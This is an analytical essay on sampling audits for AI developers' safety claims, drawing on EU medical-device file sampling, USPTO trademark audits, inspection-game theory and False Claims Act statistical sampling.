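The law requires notified bodies to select devices "on a representative basis". The notified body chooses the devices by judgement, not at random, and must record its reasons. It has to consider how novel the technology is, how similar the devices are in design, manufacture and sterilisation, what they are for, and what earlier assessments found. The Coordination Group also wants it to consider risk, which normally means assessing novel devices before familiar ones, unless there are specific concerns about the familiar ones. The notified body shouldn't reassess a device until it has sampled all the others, except in response to incident reports or other new information.

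The result is a directed sample, which may well turn up more faults than a random one but can't show what share of all the files is faulty.

Once the notified body has selected a device, it reviews the file as thoroughly as it would for a class III device. The assessor checks the file against all the general safety and performance requirements and keeps records that let an outsider follow her judgements. If the device comes in several models or sizes, she also checks how the manufacturer has handled the differences between them.

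The Coordination Group derives this full-depth review from the wording of the law, but the review also has a practical purpose. In a family of 20, one file may represent 19 that nobody reads. If all 20 share a fault, an assessor who misses it in that file misses it in the whole family. Thorough reviews are expensive, though. Manufacturers in MedTech Europe's survey paid notified bodies an average of €37,853 per review.

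### Devices that are always checked

The notified body must assess some devices in the middle classes individually rather than by sampling. It must assess the file on every class IIb implant, except for a list of familiar items such as sutures, dental fillings, screws and plates. In classes B and C, it must assess every diagnostic test that patients use on themselves or that staff use near the patient, and every companion diagnostic, which helps to decide whether a particular medicine suits a patient.

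An intermediate arrangement applies to certain class IIb devices that give patients medicines or remove them from the body. The notified body may check most of the evidence for only a sample of these devices, but it must assess the clinical evaluation, which covers safety and performance in patients, for every one.

Both arrangements could work for AI claims. An auditor could check all 20 claims about biological weapons and one from each of the other 11 domains, which would take 31 checks before release instead of 12. Or she could check one essential piece of evidence for every claim, such as whether the developer ran the test on the variant named in the claim, and examine the rest of the evidence only for a sample. The second arrangement seems especially attractive when one kind of evidence is easy to check and likely to reveal a serious fault.

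### What the family adds

The faulty cyber test makes all 20 claims in its family false. If every other claim is true, an auditor who checks one claim per family is certain to find the fault. If she instead draws her 12 checks at random from the whole portfolio, she has only a 66% chance of finding it.

Now suppose each family contains exactly one false claim. If she picks one claim at random in each family, she has a 19 in 20 chance of missing the false claim in that family. She misses all 12 with probability (19/20)^12, or 54%, so her detection probability is 46%. If she instead picks 12 claims at random from the whole portfolio, the formula for the miss probability gives a detection probability of 47%. Sampling by family no longer helps, because every family has the same number of false claims.

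The table compares the two methods for larger samples, assuming that a check always reveals a false claim.

| Checks | One family all false, drawn by family | One family all false, drawn from whole portfolio | One false claim in every family, drawn by family | One false claim in every family, drawn from whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (1 per family) | 100% | 66% | 46% | 47% |
| 24 (2 per family) | 100% | 89% | 72% | 73% |
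| 36 (3 per family) | 100% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| 48 (4 per family) | 100% | 99% | 93% | 94% |

Sampling by family is most useful when the auditor can make only a few checks and the faults affect whole families. With 48 checks, drawing from the whole portfolio is almost as likely to find a bad family. The advantage is also much smaller if only half the claims in one family are false. One check per family then finds a false claim 50% of the time, compared with 41% for 12 checks drawn from the whole portfolio.

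The additional checks help most when false claims are scattered across families. If every family contains one false claim, making three checks per family instead of one raises the probability of detection from 46% to 86%.

The EU rule corresponds to the second row of the table at the 5% rate and to the fourth row at the 15% rate. But the notified body completes only the checks in the first row before the products go on sale, and does the rest over the following five years, while patients are using the devices. An AI model may well be obsolete within five years, so an auditor who adopted this rule would have to do the later checks much sooner.

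The advantage of sampling by family depends on whether the claims in a family share causes of failure, and no sampling plan can guarantee that they do for AI variants.

### When the declarer can guess the choice

The percentages in the table also assume that the auditor picks at random within each family. If she always checked the newest variant in each family and the developer knew it, the developer could test those 12 variants properly and invent the other 228 claims. Her sample would be clean even though 95% of the claims were false. If she picked one claim per family at random, she would almost certainly catch this, since each check would have a 95% chance of selecting an invented claim.

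Predictable checks cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose every family contains one false claim. If the developer can predict which claim the auditor will check in each family, it can make sure that claim is true, and her detection probability falls from 46% to zero.

A manufacturer under the EU rule can partly predict which files a notified body will assess, because notified bodies favour novel devices and rarely return to a file they have already assessed. It can't be sure which of its older devices they will choose over the next five years, which gives some protection. But the guidance doesn't require notified bodies to choose any files at random.

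Adding a random element would take little extra work. Suppose the auditor makes three checks per family, two on the claims she considers riskiest and one drawn by lot from the remaining 18. If the developer has hidden one false claim in every family and correctly guessed which claims she would consider risky, the two directed checks find nothing, but the random ones still catch at least one of the 12 false claims half the time. Drawing all three checks at random would raise that chance to 86%. Directed checks are probably still more useful than random ones if the developer can't anticipate them and the auditor's suspicions are good.

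### Square roots and calculated ratings

A company with many shops or offices can get a single certificate for the management system they share, and the certifier visits only some of the sites. IAF MD 1, a document of the International Accreditation Forum, requires the first audit to cover at least the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. The certifier must choose at least a quarter of that sample at random. For an organisation with 240 similar sites, the minimum is 16 visits, four of them to sites chosen at random.

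The square-root rule is a compromise between sampling a fixed number of sites and sampling a fixed percentage. It is easy to calculate, but it doesn't give a fixed level of assurance. It requires 10 visits for 100 sites and 100 visits for 10,000. Suppose for simplicity that the certifier chooses all the sites at random. If a tenth of the sites are bad, the chance of visiting at least one of them is 67% in the smaller organisation and almost 100% in the larger one. If only one site is bad, the chance of visiting it is 10% in the smaller organisation and 1% in the larger one.

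US energy regulators use families differently. Manufacturers of commercial air conditioners and some other equipment sell many models, and the federal rule 10 CFR 429.70 lets them calculate a model's efficiency instead of testing it. The manufacturer must first validate its calculation method by testing real models, usually at least two from each class of equipment. For each tested model, the calculated efficiency may not exceed the measured one by more than 5%.

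The tests here check the method that produces all the other ratings. An untested air conditioner has its own calculated rating, and there is some evidence that such calculations are accurate for its class. The untested device in the EU has a weaker connection to the tested one, because the manufacturer prepared both files under the same quality management system but could have done one well and the other badly. The energy rule also has a gap, since the manufacturer picks the models for the validation tests and could pick ones that suit its method.

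### Is 15% worth the cost?

MedTech Europe's main complaint about the EU rule is its cost. Its 2025 paper, which covers only diagnostic tests, uses survey data on 3,256 tests in class B, 1,293 in class C and 260 in class D, the highest-risk class. Notified bodies assess every file in class D. If they also sampled 15% of classes B and C, they would read 942 files per certification cycle and charge about €35.7 million, more than half of it for class B. At 5%, they would read 488 files and charge about €18.5 million. MedTech Europe wants to end routine sampling of class B after the first certificate and set the rate for class C at 5%. Notified bodies would then read 325 files and charge about €12.3 million.

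The association's argument that spending the most on class B is out of proportion to the risk isn't very convincing. Class B costs the most because it contains more than 12 times as many tests as class D. A notified body reads the file for every class D test, but even at a 15% sampling rate it reads the file for only about one in seven class B tests.

The complaint about small firms is stronger. A company with five devices in five families has all five files assessed before certification, while a company with 100 devices in the same five families may also have only five assessed. During the life of the certificate, the small company has few files left to sample, so the notified body repeatedly assesses the same ones. MedTech Europe estimates that the fees for a certificate total €585,718 over five years, including much besides sampling. That is about 29% of one year's turnover for a company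 that turns over €2 million a year. The TÜV Association, which defends sampling, agrees that the present rule disproportionately burdens manufacturers with few products.

MedTech Europe also doubts that the extra reviews improve safety. It says sampling is meant to test the manufacturer's quality management system, not the individual device, and that auditors already sample files when they certify such systems under ISO 13485, an international standard. Devices in the same group are often so similar that reading several files repeats the same work. If a device does cause problems, the manufacturer should find them through the monitoring it must do after sale.

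If the aim is to test the system, a few files may well be enough, because a bad system should affect many of them. In the running example, cutting the sampling rate from 15% to 5% does not change the chance of finding a family in which every claim is false, but it lowers the chance of finding scattered faults from 93% to 72%. The argument from similarity therefore works only if similar devices have the same faults, and a regulator can hardly learn whether they do without sometimes checking more than one device per family. Monitoring after sale reveals a fault only once people are using the device.

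Data on what the reviews find could settle much of this dispute. If second and third files in a family almost never revealed a fault that the first had not, MedTech Europe would have a strong case for a lower rate. Its simulations estimate how many files and euros a lower rate would save, but not how many faults reviewers would miss.

### The pending reform

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the law. According to Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, an evaluation had concluded that the existing rules caused unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices.

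The proposal would reduce sampling further than MedTech Europe asked for in its 2025 paper. For medium-risk devices, the law firm A&O Shearman summarises the change as a reduction to one representative device per category or generic device group. Under the proposed wording, reproduced in the TÜV Association's slides, the notified body would no longer have to continue sampling files after certification. It "may" assess more files "for cause" if data from the market or other good grounds give it reason for concern. For class B diagnostic tests, it would have to assess only one device before certification, however many categories the manufacturer sells in. Even in class III, where notified bodies now assess every file, one device per group would be enough for "well-established technology".

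The proposal would also remove the general five-year limit on certificates, according to the UK government's summary, but notified bodies would still carry out periodic reviews based on risk. The current rule measures its 15% over the life of a certificate, so it would need a new period if certificates had no expiry date.

Under a rule of this kind, the auditor would check 12 of the 240 claims, then check more only where something looked wrong. She would still be certain to find a family in which every claim was false. If each family contained one false claim, her chance of finding any would be 46%, compared with 72% under the present rule at its lower rate. Checks for cause could make up the difference, but only if a false claim produces a visible sign before she checks it. A device that injures patients will probably generate incident reports, but a false claim that a model can't help with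 a biological weapon might produce no sign until somebody used the model for that purpose.

MedTech Europe (2026) defends the proposal as better targeted. It points out that annual surveillance, advance approval of changes and continuous reporting would all remain, alongside targeted file reviews. The TÜV Association replies that notified bodies could no longer assess files systematically and that this would put patients at risk. Both organisations have a financial interest in the outcome, since manufacturers pay notified bodies for the reviews.

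The TÜV Association has made a counter-proposal that it thinks regulators could adopt more quickly, by rewriting the guidance rather than the law. It would define families by a coarser level of the product list, with 930 codes instead of 2,027, so that manufacturers would need fewer reviews before certification. After certification, the notified body would assess one device from each family every year, unless it had covered the same product in the previous three years. It would also have to sample at least 15% of devices in the first three years. After that, the rate could fall to 10% or 5% if the manufacturer did well, and rise again if it did badly.

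Unlike the present percentages, the sampling rate would thus depend on the manufacturer's record. This would reward manufacturers for keeping all their files in order, as long as they couldn't guess which ones the notified body would read next. Team-NB (2026) has made a related proposal for a new article in the law on "risk-adaptive surveillance", under which a device's classification would determine how often and how intensively notified bodies audit manufacturers, sample files and test products.

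Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants simpler requirements, particularly for small companies, but insists on maintaining patient safety standards. It also wants notified bodies to make more use of earlier assessments and audits instead of asking for new documents. The full Parliament was due to vote in its session of 14 to 17 December, after which it could begin negotiations with the Council, which represents the national governments. Notified bodies still have to sample files both before and after certification until an agreed text takes effect.

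## What do random audits find, and do they keep declarers honest?

Notified bodies choose device files by judgement, so their findings can't show how often manufacturers' declarations are false. In the US Patent and Trademark Office's first 500 random audits, about half the trademark owners did not back up what they had sworn. Much like the developer with 240 claims, trademark owners declare many items at once, submit evidence for a few, and know that the office will probably never ask about the others.

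### One specimen per class

A US trademark registration lists the goods and services that the owner sells under the mark, grouped into numbered classes. Shirts, hats and coats, for example, all belong to Class 25. An item may stay on the list only while the owner uses the mark for it, though some temporary breaks are excused. Between the fifth and sixth years after registration, and later every ten years, the owner must swear that the mark is still in use for every item. But the owner has to attach a specimen, such as a photograph of the labelled product, for only one item in each class. A company that has stopped selling hats and coats can therefore keep them on the list by swearing falsely and sending a photograph of a shirt.

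In 2012 the USPTO began a pilot to find out how many of these declarations were accurate. It randomly selected 500 registrations whose owners were filing declarations and asked for proof of use for two more items in each class. According to its *Post Registration Proof of Use Pilot Status Report* (2014), owners who deleted the queried items, or didn't answer fully, could face demands for further proof.

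The owners of 253 of the 500 registrations (51%) failed to verify the declared use. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2017), owners deleted some goods or services from 175 registrations (35%), and the office cancelled another 78 (16%) because the owners failed to respond completely. The office eventually accepted 422 of the 500 declarations, many of them with a shorter list of items, according to USPTO's *Changes in Requirements for Affidavits or Declarations of Use* (2017).

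Because the 500 registrations were drawn at random, the result has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. But the office also made sure it had enough registrations of each legal type, so the overall figure may not weight the types as the register does. Of the registrations based on use in the United States, 45% failed, compared with 71% of those that came through the Madrid Protocol, an international filing treaty (Pressey and Baker, 2021, *Post registration audit program*). Many foreign trademark offices don't require any use before registration, so a foreign owner can legitimately file in the United States with a long list of products she has never sold there.

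### The permanent programme

The office made the audits permanent in November 2017. Under the rules in USPTO's *Post Registration Audit Program*, the office can randomly select a registration if the owner filed her declaration on time and the list has at least one class with four or more items, or at least two classes with two or more. The owner receives a letter asking for proof of two more items in each audited class. If she provides it and the declaration has no other problems, the audit ends. If she can't prove one of the items, or deletes it, the office normally sends a second letter asking for proof of everything else in that class. It usually doesn't ask for more proof in the classes that passed. An owner who ignores the letters loses the whole registration.

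Under this rule, the developer of the 240-claim portfolio would submit evidence for one variant in each of the 12 domains. The auditor would ask about two more in each domain, for a total of 24 checks. If a cyber claim failed, the developer would have to prove the other 17 cyber claims or withdraw them, but the other 11 domains would be unaffected.

Owners who delete an item during an audit pay $250 per class, and sometimes a $100 surcharge. The fee dates from January 2021. Owners pay no deletion fee if they delete unused items before filing the declaration or in the declaration itself.

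When the office wrote the rule, it expected to audit up to about 10% of eligible declarations at first, but it has probably audited fewer. *Stronger Fraud Risk Management Could Improve the Integrity of the Trademark System* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts about 5,000 audits a year from 2019 to 2022. Owners filed about 159,000 declarations in the 2016 fiscal year, so that is roughly 3% of all declarations and a somewhat larger share of the eligible ones. The office's public advisory committee, TPAC (2024), puts the number at over 10,000 audits a year since 2017, but this doesn't match GAO's counts or the committee's own figure of 4,723 for 2024.

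The permanent audits have found about as much as the pilot did. Among owners who replied to audits between 2018 and mid-2021, 53% deleted at least one item. By September 2025 the USPTO had opened 35,942 audits and cancelled 5,107 registrations entirely, according to its *Post registration audit program statistics*. The same source gives a figure of 47.59% for registrations with deletions. The office doesn't state whether that is a percentage of all audits or only of those that owners answered, though it used the second definition for a similar figure in 2021.

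### From registrations to items

A registration failed the pilot unless the owner could prove every item the office asked about, and most lists contain other items that she could have proved. The pilot therefore doesn't show that half of all declared items were false.

Suppose the office checks two items per registration, and each independently fails with probability p. Both pass with probability (1 − p)², so the share of registrations with at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)². If that share is 35%, p is 1 − √0.65, or 19%. If it is 51%, p is 30%.

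Which of these is closer depends on the 78 registrations whose owners didn't respond properly. Those owners may have gone out of business, in which case none of their items were in use, or they may have sold everything on the list and missed a letter. GAO leaves them out of its deletion rate for this reason. The table shows what the pilot implies about items under three assumptions. The last column assumes that the two items always pass or fail together, as they would if an owner had stopped trading, instead of independently.

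| Assumption about the 78 | Registrations with a failure | Items failing, if independent | Items failing, if always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All their items were in use | 35% | 19% | 35% |
| They resembled the owners who replied | 41% | 23% | 41% |
| Each had at least one failure | 51% | 30% | 51% |

The range from 19% to 51% comes from the same 500 audits. More audits would make the registration rates more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. To narrow it, the office would have to find out why owners don't reply and record the result for each item. GAO found that the office's records were too inconsistent to report how many items the audits had removed.

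The true rate per item could also be lower than 19%, because the office asks about two items per class and many registrations cover several classes. If every registration had three classes, the office would check six items per registration, and a 35% failure rate per registration would imply only 7% per item. The audit also excludes the item the owner chose to document, which she presumably still sells. In a class of four items, if that item is in use and the other three each have a 19% chance of failing, the average failure rate for the class is about 14%.

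The same problem would arise if a regulator announced what share of AI developers had failed an audit. Suppose 5% of safety claims are false, independently of each other. If an auditor checks two claims per developer, about 10% of developers will fail. If she checks 24, about 71% will fail, though the developers are no less honest. A regulator who wants to compare two years or two countries has to report failures per claim.

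A failed audit doesn't prove that a declaration was false. One lawyer told GAO about deleting goods that clients were selling, because they couldn't produce evidence the office would accept and didn't want to spend more on trying. Lawyers also said that the office examines evidence more strictly in an audit than in the original application. A developer who ran a test properly but lost the logs would likewise struggle to prove a true declaration.

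GAO's best-known conclusion from the audits is that more than a million registrations may contain false or inaccurate claims. It reached this figure by multiplying the 2021 deletion rate, 49.5%, by the 2.8 million registrations then active. But the office sampled only registrations that were due for renewal and had several items, so the audits provide no direct evidence about registrations that are two years old, for example, or that cover a single product. Even so, the total may well exceed a million.

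### Choosing where to look

Several trademark lawyers told GAO that USPTO should stop auditing at random and concentrate on registrations likely to contain false claims. In October 2024 USPTO adopted part of this suggestion, keeping the random audits and adding directed ones (*Changes in Post-Registration Audit Selection for Affidavits or Declarations of Use*, 2024). It now looks for photographs that seem digitally altered and for printouts from "specimen farms", which are websites that look like shops but exist to supply fake evidence of sales. Common signs, according to USPTO, include placeholder text, the same product information in several listings, and goods that can't be delivered to the United States. In a directed audit, USPTO can demand proof for every item listed in the registration in its first letter.

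Directed checks can find many false claims. In the 2024 fiscal year, the head of the USPTO opened 603 proceedings of another kind, which remove goods and services from trademark registrations if the owner never used the mark for them or wasn't using it when the law required. They removed 7,484 goods and services, or about 12 per proceeding. The total has since passed 50,000, mostly from registrations linked to specimen farms, according to USPTO's *50,000 goods and services canceled from trademark registrations using TMA proceedings*.

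But mixing directed checks with random ones can distort an estimate of how common false claims are. The office publishes combined results for its random and directed audits. Suppose 45% of 4,000 random audits and 90% of 1,000 directed audits ended in failure. The combined rate would be 54%, and a reader might think that trademark owners had become less honest when the office had only become better at choosing whom to audit. Publishing the two rates separately would avoid this.

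SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers used widely to compare how well models write code. A model has to fix a reported fault in a real program, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the set. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of the problems. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

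About 82 of the 138 audited problems (59.4%) were faulty, but that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because the 138 were not a random sample. OpenAI explains that it chose problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 independent runs. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model fail, so this selection favored problems with broken tests. The faulty problems found make up 16% of the full 500, which is the true rate only if the other 362 are all sound. The audit gives no figure for those 362, though the way OpenAI chose the 138 suggests that such faults are rarer among them. The selection would also tend to miss tests so lenient that they accept wrong solutions, because a model would usually pass them.

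The audit was still reasonable, because OpenAI had to decide whether to keep using the benchmark. By then the leading models were solving most of the sound problems, so the differences between them depended heavily on the hard problems, which were where the broken tests were. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and reviewing a random selection this way would have turned up fewer faults. The research organisation Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

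Adding a small random sample of the remaining 362 problems would have made it possible to estimate the overall fault rate. If 5 out of 50 sampled problems had been faulty, the best estimate would be about 36 faulty problems among the 362, and about 118, or 24%, in the whole benchmark.

### When honesty pays

An audit of 3% of declarations can directly correct only a small part of the register. To do more, it has to influence the owners it never contacts.

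Suppose a developer gains g from making a false claim, the auditor checks that claim with probability π, and a check always exposes it. If caught, the developer loses the gain and pays a penalty F. On average, lying is then worth (1 − π)g − πF, and honesty is worth nothing. Honesty therefore pays when

F > g(1 − π)/π

If the auditor checks 15% of claims, F must exceed 5.7 times the gain (0.85/0.15). At 10% it must exceed 9 times the gain, and at 5%, 19 times.

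For small gains these are ordinary fines, but an AI developer may gain a great deal from a false safety claim. If the claim lets the company release a model that earns $100 million, the penalty at 15% coverage has to exceed about $570 million. A regulator may lack the power to impose that much, and a young company may be unable to pay it. The regulator can instead raise the audit rate, π. Solving the same condition for π gives π > g/(g + F), so if the largest possible fine is $50 million and the gain is $100 million, the auditor must check such claims more than two thirds of the time. This is a reason to check developers more often when they have more to gain from lying, even if nothing looks suspicious.

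The penalty must be even larger if checks miss some false claims. If a check exposes a false claim only 80% of the time, 15% coverage catches only 12% of false claims, and the penalty must exceed 7.3 times the gain. When an academic suggested requiring a photograph of every item on a trademark application, trademark officials told GAO that dishonest applicants had become better at faking images, so requiring more images would mainly burden honest applicants. AI developers could also fabricate test logs, and asking for more logs would do little to stop them if auditors couldn't recognize the fakes.

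A developer that makes many false claims is easier to deter, provided that one discovery leads the auditor to the rest. Suppose the auditor checks 24 of the 240 claims at random and 12 of the 240 are false. She has a 73% chance of finding at least one. If she then uncovers all 12 and cancels the gains, a total penalty of about 4.5g is enough to make the false claims unprofitable, whereas deterring a developer with a single false claim takes a penalty of 9g. The trademark office's second letter applies this principle within a class. It discourages owners from falsely declaring many items but does not further deter an owner who has only one unused item.

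### Have trademark owners become more honest?

By this arithmetic, the trademark fees are far too low to deter anyone. Say an owner declares ten items in a class, with a specimen for one and no evidence for the other nine. The office audits about 3% of declarations and asks about two of the nine, so it has roughly a 0.7% chance of asking about any particular one in its first letter. The expected fee for leaving an unused item on the list is 0.7% of $250, or less than $2. An owner who cared only about the fee would keep any unused item worth more than that to her.

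An audited declarer may also have to pay a lawyer to answer the letters, and she loses the registration if she misses a deadline. Making a knowingly false declaration is a crime, though the office would have to show that she knew it was false. Some lawyers told GAO that the audits help them persuade clients to claim only what they use, because the lawyers can point to a definite risk.

If the audits deterred false declarations, owners would remove unused items before filing, and fewer audits would end in deletions. GAO found that the share ending in deletions fell from 57% of answered audits in 2018 to 49.5% in 2021. But nearly all of the lasting improvement was among registrations based on use in the United States, where the rate fell from 51% to 44%. Among Madrid registrations, the rate was 72% in 2018 and 68% or 69% in the next three years. American owners may be more likely to hear about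 the audits, or foreign owners may never learn that the American rule differs from their own.

The last year is also hard to compare with the others. Pressey and Baker note that the office opened no new audits from January to March 2021, while it prepared to charge the deletion fee, and GAO's data for that year end in June. The fee could have raised or lowered the figure. It encourages owners to clear their lists early, as intended, but it also encourages an owner already under audit to search harder for evidence instead of deleting an item.

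Officials told GAO that they didn't know how the audits were affecting owners who had not been audited, because their systems couldn't track who was deleting unused items in advance. After more than 27,000 random audits, the office knew a good deal about the declarations it had checked but very little about whether the audits had made other declarations more accurate. A regulator of AI claims could look for this effect by recording how many claims developers withdraw or narrow before each audit. It could also vary the audit rate between randomly chosen groups of developers and compare their later failures, although there may be too few developers for that to work.

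### Keeping the declarer guessing

The deterrence condition treats the auditor's behaviour as fixed, but she also has choices. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey the mathematics of conflicts in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following the rules. If the auditor always checks, the developer will be honest and her checks will seem like a waste of money, but if she then stops, the developer will start to lie. Neither side can settle on a predictable course, so in the simplest version of the game both act at random.

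The inspector then checks with probability g/(g + F), which makes the developer indifferent between lying and being honest. The developer lies just often enough to make the inspector indifferent about checking. If a check costs $1,000 and catching a false claim prevents $100,000 of harm, the developer lies 1% of the time. A higher fine doesn't reduce this percentage, because the inspector responds by checking less.

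The inspector can do better by committing to a rate in advance. If she announces that she will check slightly more often than g/(g + F), and the developer believes her, the developer does best by being honest. Avenhaus and his co-authors call this inspector leadership. She should announce only the rate, not which claims she will check.

In 2021, Pressey and Baker, who ran the trademark office's audits, told trademark owners that the office planned at least 5,000 audits a year and that "your chance of an audit is increasing". The number then stayed at about 5,000 and fell below that in 2024. An owner who follows the published figures has little reason to believe the next such warning. An inspector who has promised a rate is tempted to save money by doing fewer checks, since each check looks unnecessary once people are behaving well. Writing the rate into law may help.

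### Checking one claim out of several

Economists have also asked how much a listener can learn when she can check only one part of what someone tells her. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a speaker who wants a listener to grant a request. Whether she should grant it depends on two facts, both known to the speaker. The speaker can claim anything, the listener can check one fact, and her only penalty for a lie is to refuse the request.

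Suppose an auditor can check only one of two claims about a model, one about cyber and one about biology, and should approve the model only if both are true. She might face a developer for whom both claims are true, only the cyber claim is true, or only the biology claim is true. All three will say that both are true. If she approves the sound developer after checking the cyber claim, she would also have approved the developer whose cyber claim alone is true, and the same goes for biology. So if she always approves the sound developer, her chances of wrongly approving the other two add up to at least 100%. Choosing the claim by coin toss gives each of them a 50% chance of approval. She can lower that total only by sometimes refusing the sound developer, and whatever she asks them, her three error rates will still add up to at least 100%.

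The listener can do better when the facts are matters of degree. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, each of two qualities is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the listener should agree if they add up to at least 1. Her best rule is to let the speaker choose which quality she checks, and to agree if it is at least two thirds. She then makes the wrong decision one time in six. Letting the declarer choose the evidence can therefore be reasonable if the standard is high enough to allow for that choice. It achieves very little for yes-or-no claims, because any developer with one true claim can show that one.

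Carroll and Egorov (2019) reach a more hopeful result in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*. Their listener can also check only one dimension of a report, but she picks it at random, and if she catches a lie she assumes the worst about every dimension. They show that she can often learn the whole truth this way. Whether she can depends on how the speaker's benefit grows as the listener's opinion of each dimension improves.

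Suppose a developer earns $1 million for every claim the auditor accepts, and 239 of its 240 claims are true. If it admits which claim is false, it earns $239 million. If it declares all 240 true, and the auditor checks one at random and rejects them all if the checked claim is false, it earns $240 million with probability 239/240. That also averages $239 million, so lying gains nothing. If 12 claims are false, the developer likewise averages $228 million whether it lies or not. If each additional accepted claim is worth less than the one before, honesty is strictly better, and a single random check keeps the developer honest about all 240 claims.

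Now suppose the developer may release its model only if the auditor accepts all 240 claims. Admitting that one claim is false blocks the release, while lying about it succeeds with probability 239/240, so a single random check is almost useless. Carroll and Egorov prove that full learning is impossible whenever, as here, a good opinion on one dimension is worth more when opinions on the others are good too.

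Release decisions often look more like the second case, because one dangerous capability can block a model. A regulator can influence this by letting a developer drop a weak variant and still release the others. The developer then loses less by admitting a false claim, and a small number of random checks is more effective. Trademark owners can similarly delete an item and keep the rest of the registration. The threat to reject everything also has to be believable. A regulator may hesitate to reject 240 claims because one is false, particularly if the developer says it made an honest mistake.

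### Honest mistakes

In all of these models, the declarer knows which of its claims are false. Many trademark owners probably don't know, or don't think they are lying. Officials told GAO that inaccurate claims come partly from a long-standing habit of claiming more goods than one sells, and partly from people who register marks to keep for later. An owner may also sign a renewal without checking whether the company still makes everything listed.

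If a developer doesn't know that its claim is false, a penalty for false claims can only encourage it to test the claim first. Suppose an untested claim has a 10% chance of being false, the auditor checks 15% of claims, and the developer cares about a claim being false only because of the penalty. Skipping the test then costs the developer an average of 1.5% of the penalty (0.10 × 0.15), so it will run the test only if the penalty is more than about 67 times the cost of the test. For a $10,000 evaluation, that is about $670,000. If the developer believes that the chance of error is only 1%, the penalty has to be ten times as large, and an overconfident developer may not respond to any realistic fine.

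Heavy penalties also do harm when mistakes are sincere. A careful developer will still get some claims wrong, and an auditor will sometimes fail a claim that is true. If either leads to ruin, developers may stop making useful claims or word them too vaguely to be refuted. The lawyer who deleted goods that clients were really selling reacted similarly when much less was at stake. Carroll and Egorov's rule of assuming the worst about everything fits this case badly, because one honest error is weak evidence that the developer lied elsewhere.

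Honest mistakes are in some ways easier to audit than lies. A developer that doesn't know where its errors are can't hide them among the claims an auditor is unlikely to check, so she can follow her suspicions, or even a predictable schedule, without worrying that the developer will exploit the pattern. When she finds an error, she can also ask the developer how it happened and expect help finding others with the same cause, whereas a developer that had lied would have good reason to refuse.

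## When do courts accept a sample as proof of claims nobody examined?

Suppose the auditor draws 24 of the 240 claims at random and finds that six are false. Her best estimate is that 54 of the other 216 are also false, but she can't tell which ones. This is awkward for a regulator if the law sets a separate penalty for each false claim. If the regulator fines the developer for 60 false claims, nobody will have examined 54 of them, and the developer can answer that any one of those 54 may be true.

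American courts have argued about this question for decades, mainly in cases under the False Claims Act. Congress passed the act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the army during the Civil War, and the government now uses it heavily against health-care companies that overbill public insurance programmes. Whistleblowers can sue in the government's name for a share of the money recovered. A company that loses pays three times the damage plus a penalty for every false claim, so the number of claims matters a great deal. Vega (2018), in *Should Statistical Sampling Be Used to Prove Liability*, cites a case in which the government asked for $81 million over $245,392 in actual damage because there were 8,002 claims.

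### 400 admissions for 154,621 claims

Life Care Centers of America ran more than 200 nursing homes. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid the company most for patients in the "Ultra High" category, which required at least 720 minutes of therapy a week. The government alleged that managers pushed therapists to put patients in this category whether or not they needed the therapy. It also alleged that some divisions had a "$400 club" for employees who booked $400 a day from Medicare.

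In *United States ex rel. Martin v. Life Care Centers of America* (2014), the government drew a random sample of 400 patient admissions from the 82 homes where more than 65% of therapy days were at the Ultra High level. Those homes had 54,396 admissions and 154,621 claims between them, and the government planned to project the sample's results onto the rest. In September 2014, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee refused the company's request to rule this out before trial.

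A sample of 400 admissions is large enough to estimate a total reasonably well. If half of them had contained false claims, the 95% range for all 54,396 admissions would have run from about 24,500 to 29,900. The government could not have extended the result to the company's other homes, because it had picked the 82 for their suspicious billing. If half of the 154,621 claims were false, the minimum penalty of $5,500 per false claim would come to about $425 million. For the sampled admissions alone, without projection, it would be about $3 million.

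Life Care mainly argued that a finding about one patient proves nothing about the next, because every patient is different. Whether a 90-year-old with heart trouble needs an hour of therapy, for example, depends on her strength, her memory, why she was in hospital and much else. The court replied that people use samples because items differ, and wouldn't need to if the claims were identical. Differences between patients might reduce the projection's weight as evidence, and the company could point them out to the jury.

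The company also argued that a false entry might not change a bill, because a patient who received 800 minutes of therapy, 80 of them unnecessary, would still have qualified for the top rate. The court answered that the legal test is whether a falsehood could have affected payment, and that the government's statistician could allow for such cases if they appeared in the sample. It also rejected the complaint about due process, the constitutional right to fair proceedings, because Life Care could question the government's expert and call its own.

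The act covers only people who know that a claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or act recklessly. To prove this state of mind, the government relied on the company's billing targets and employees' complaints rather than on sampling. Such evidence also gives a jury a reason to think that the unexamined claims were false in the same way as the sampled ones.

The court seems to have worried most that if the government had to prove every claim, the largest frauds would be the safest, because nobody could afford to try them. But the ruling was narrow. It let the government offer the sample as evidence, left its weight to the jury and postponed the question of whether this particular sample was reliable. No jury ever weighed the sample, because Life Care and its owner agreed in 2016 to settle for $145 million. *Life Care Centers of America Inc. Agrees to Pay $145 Million*, from the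 U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, describes the settlement as the Justice Department's largest with a nursing-home chain.

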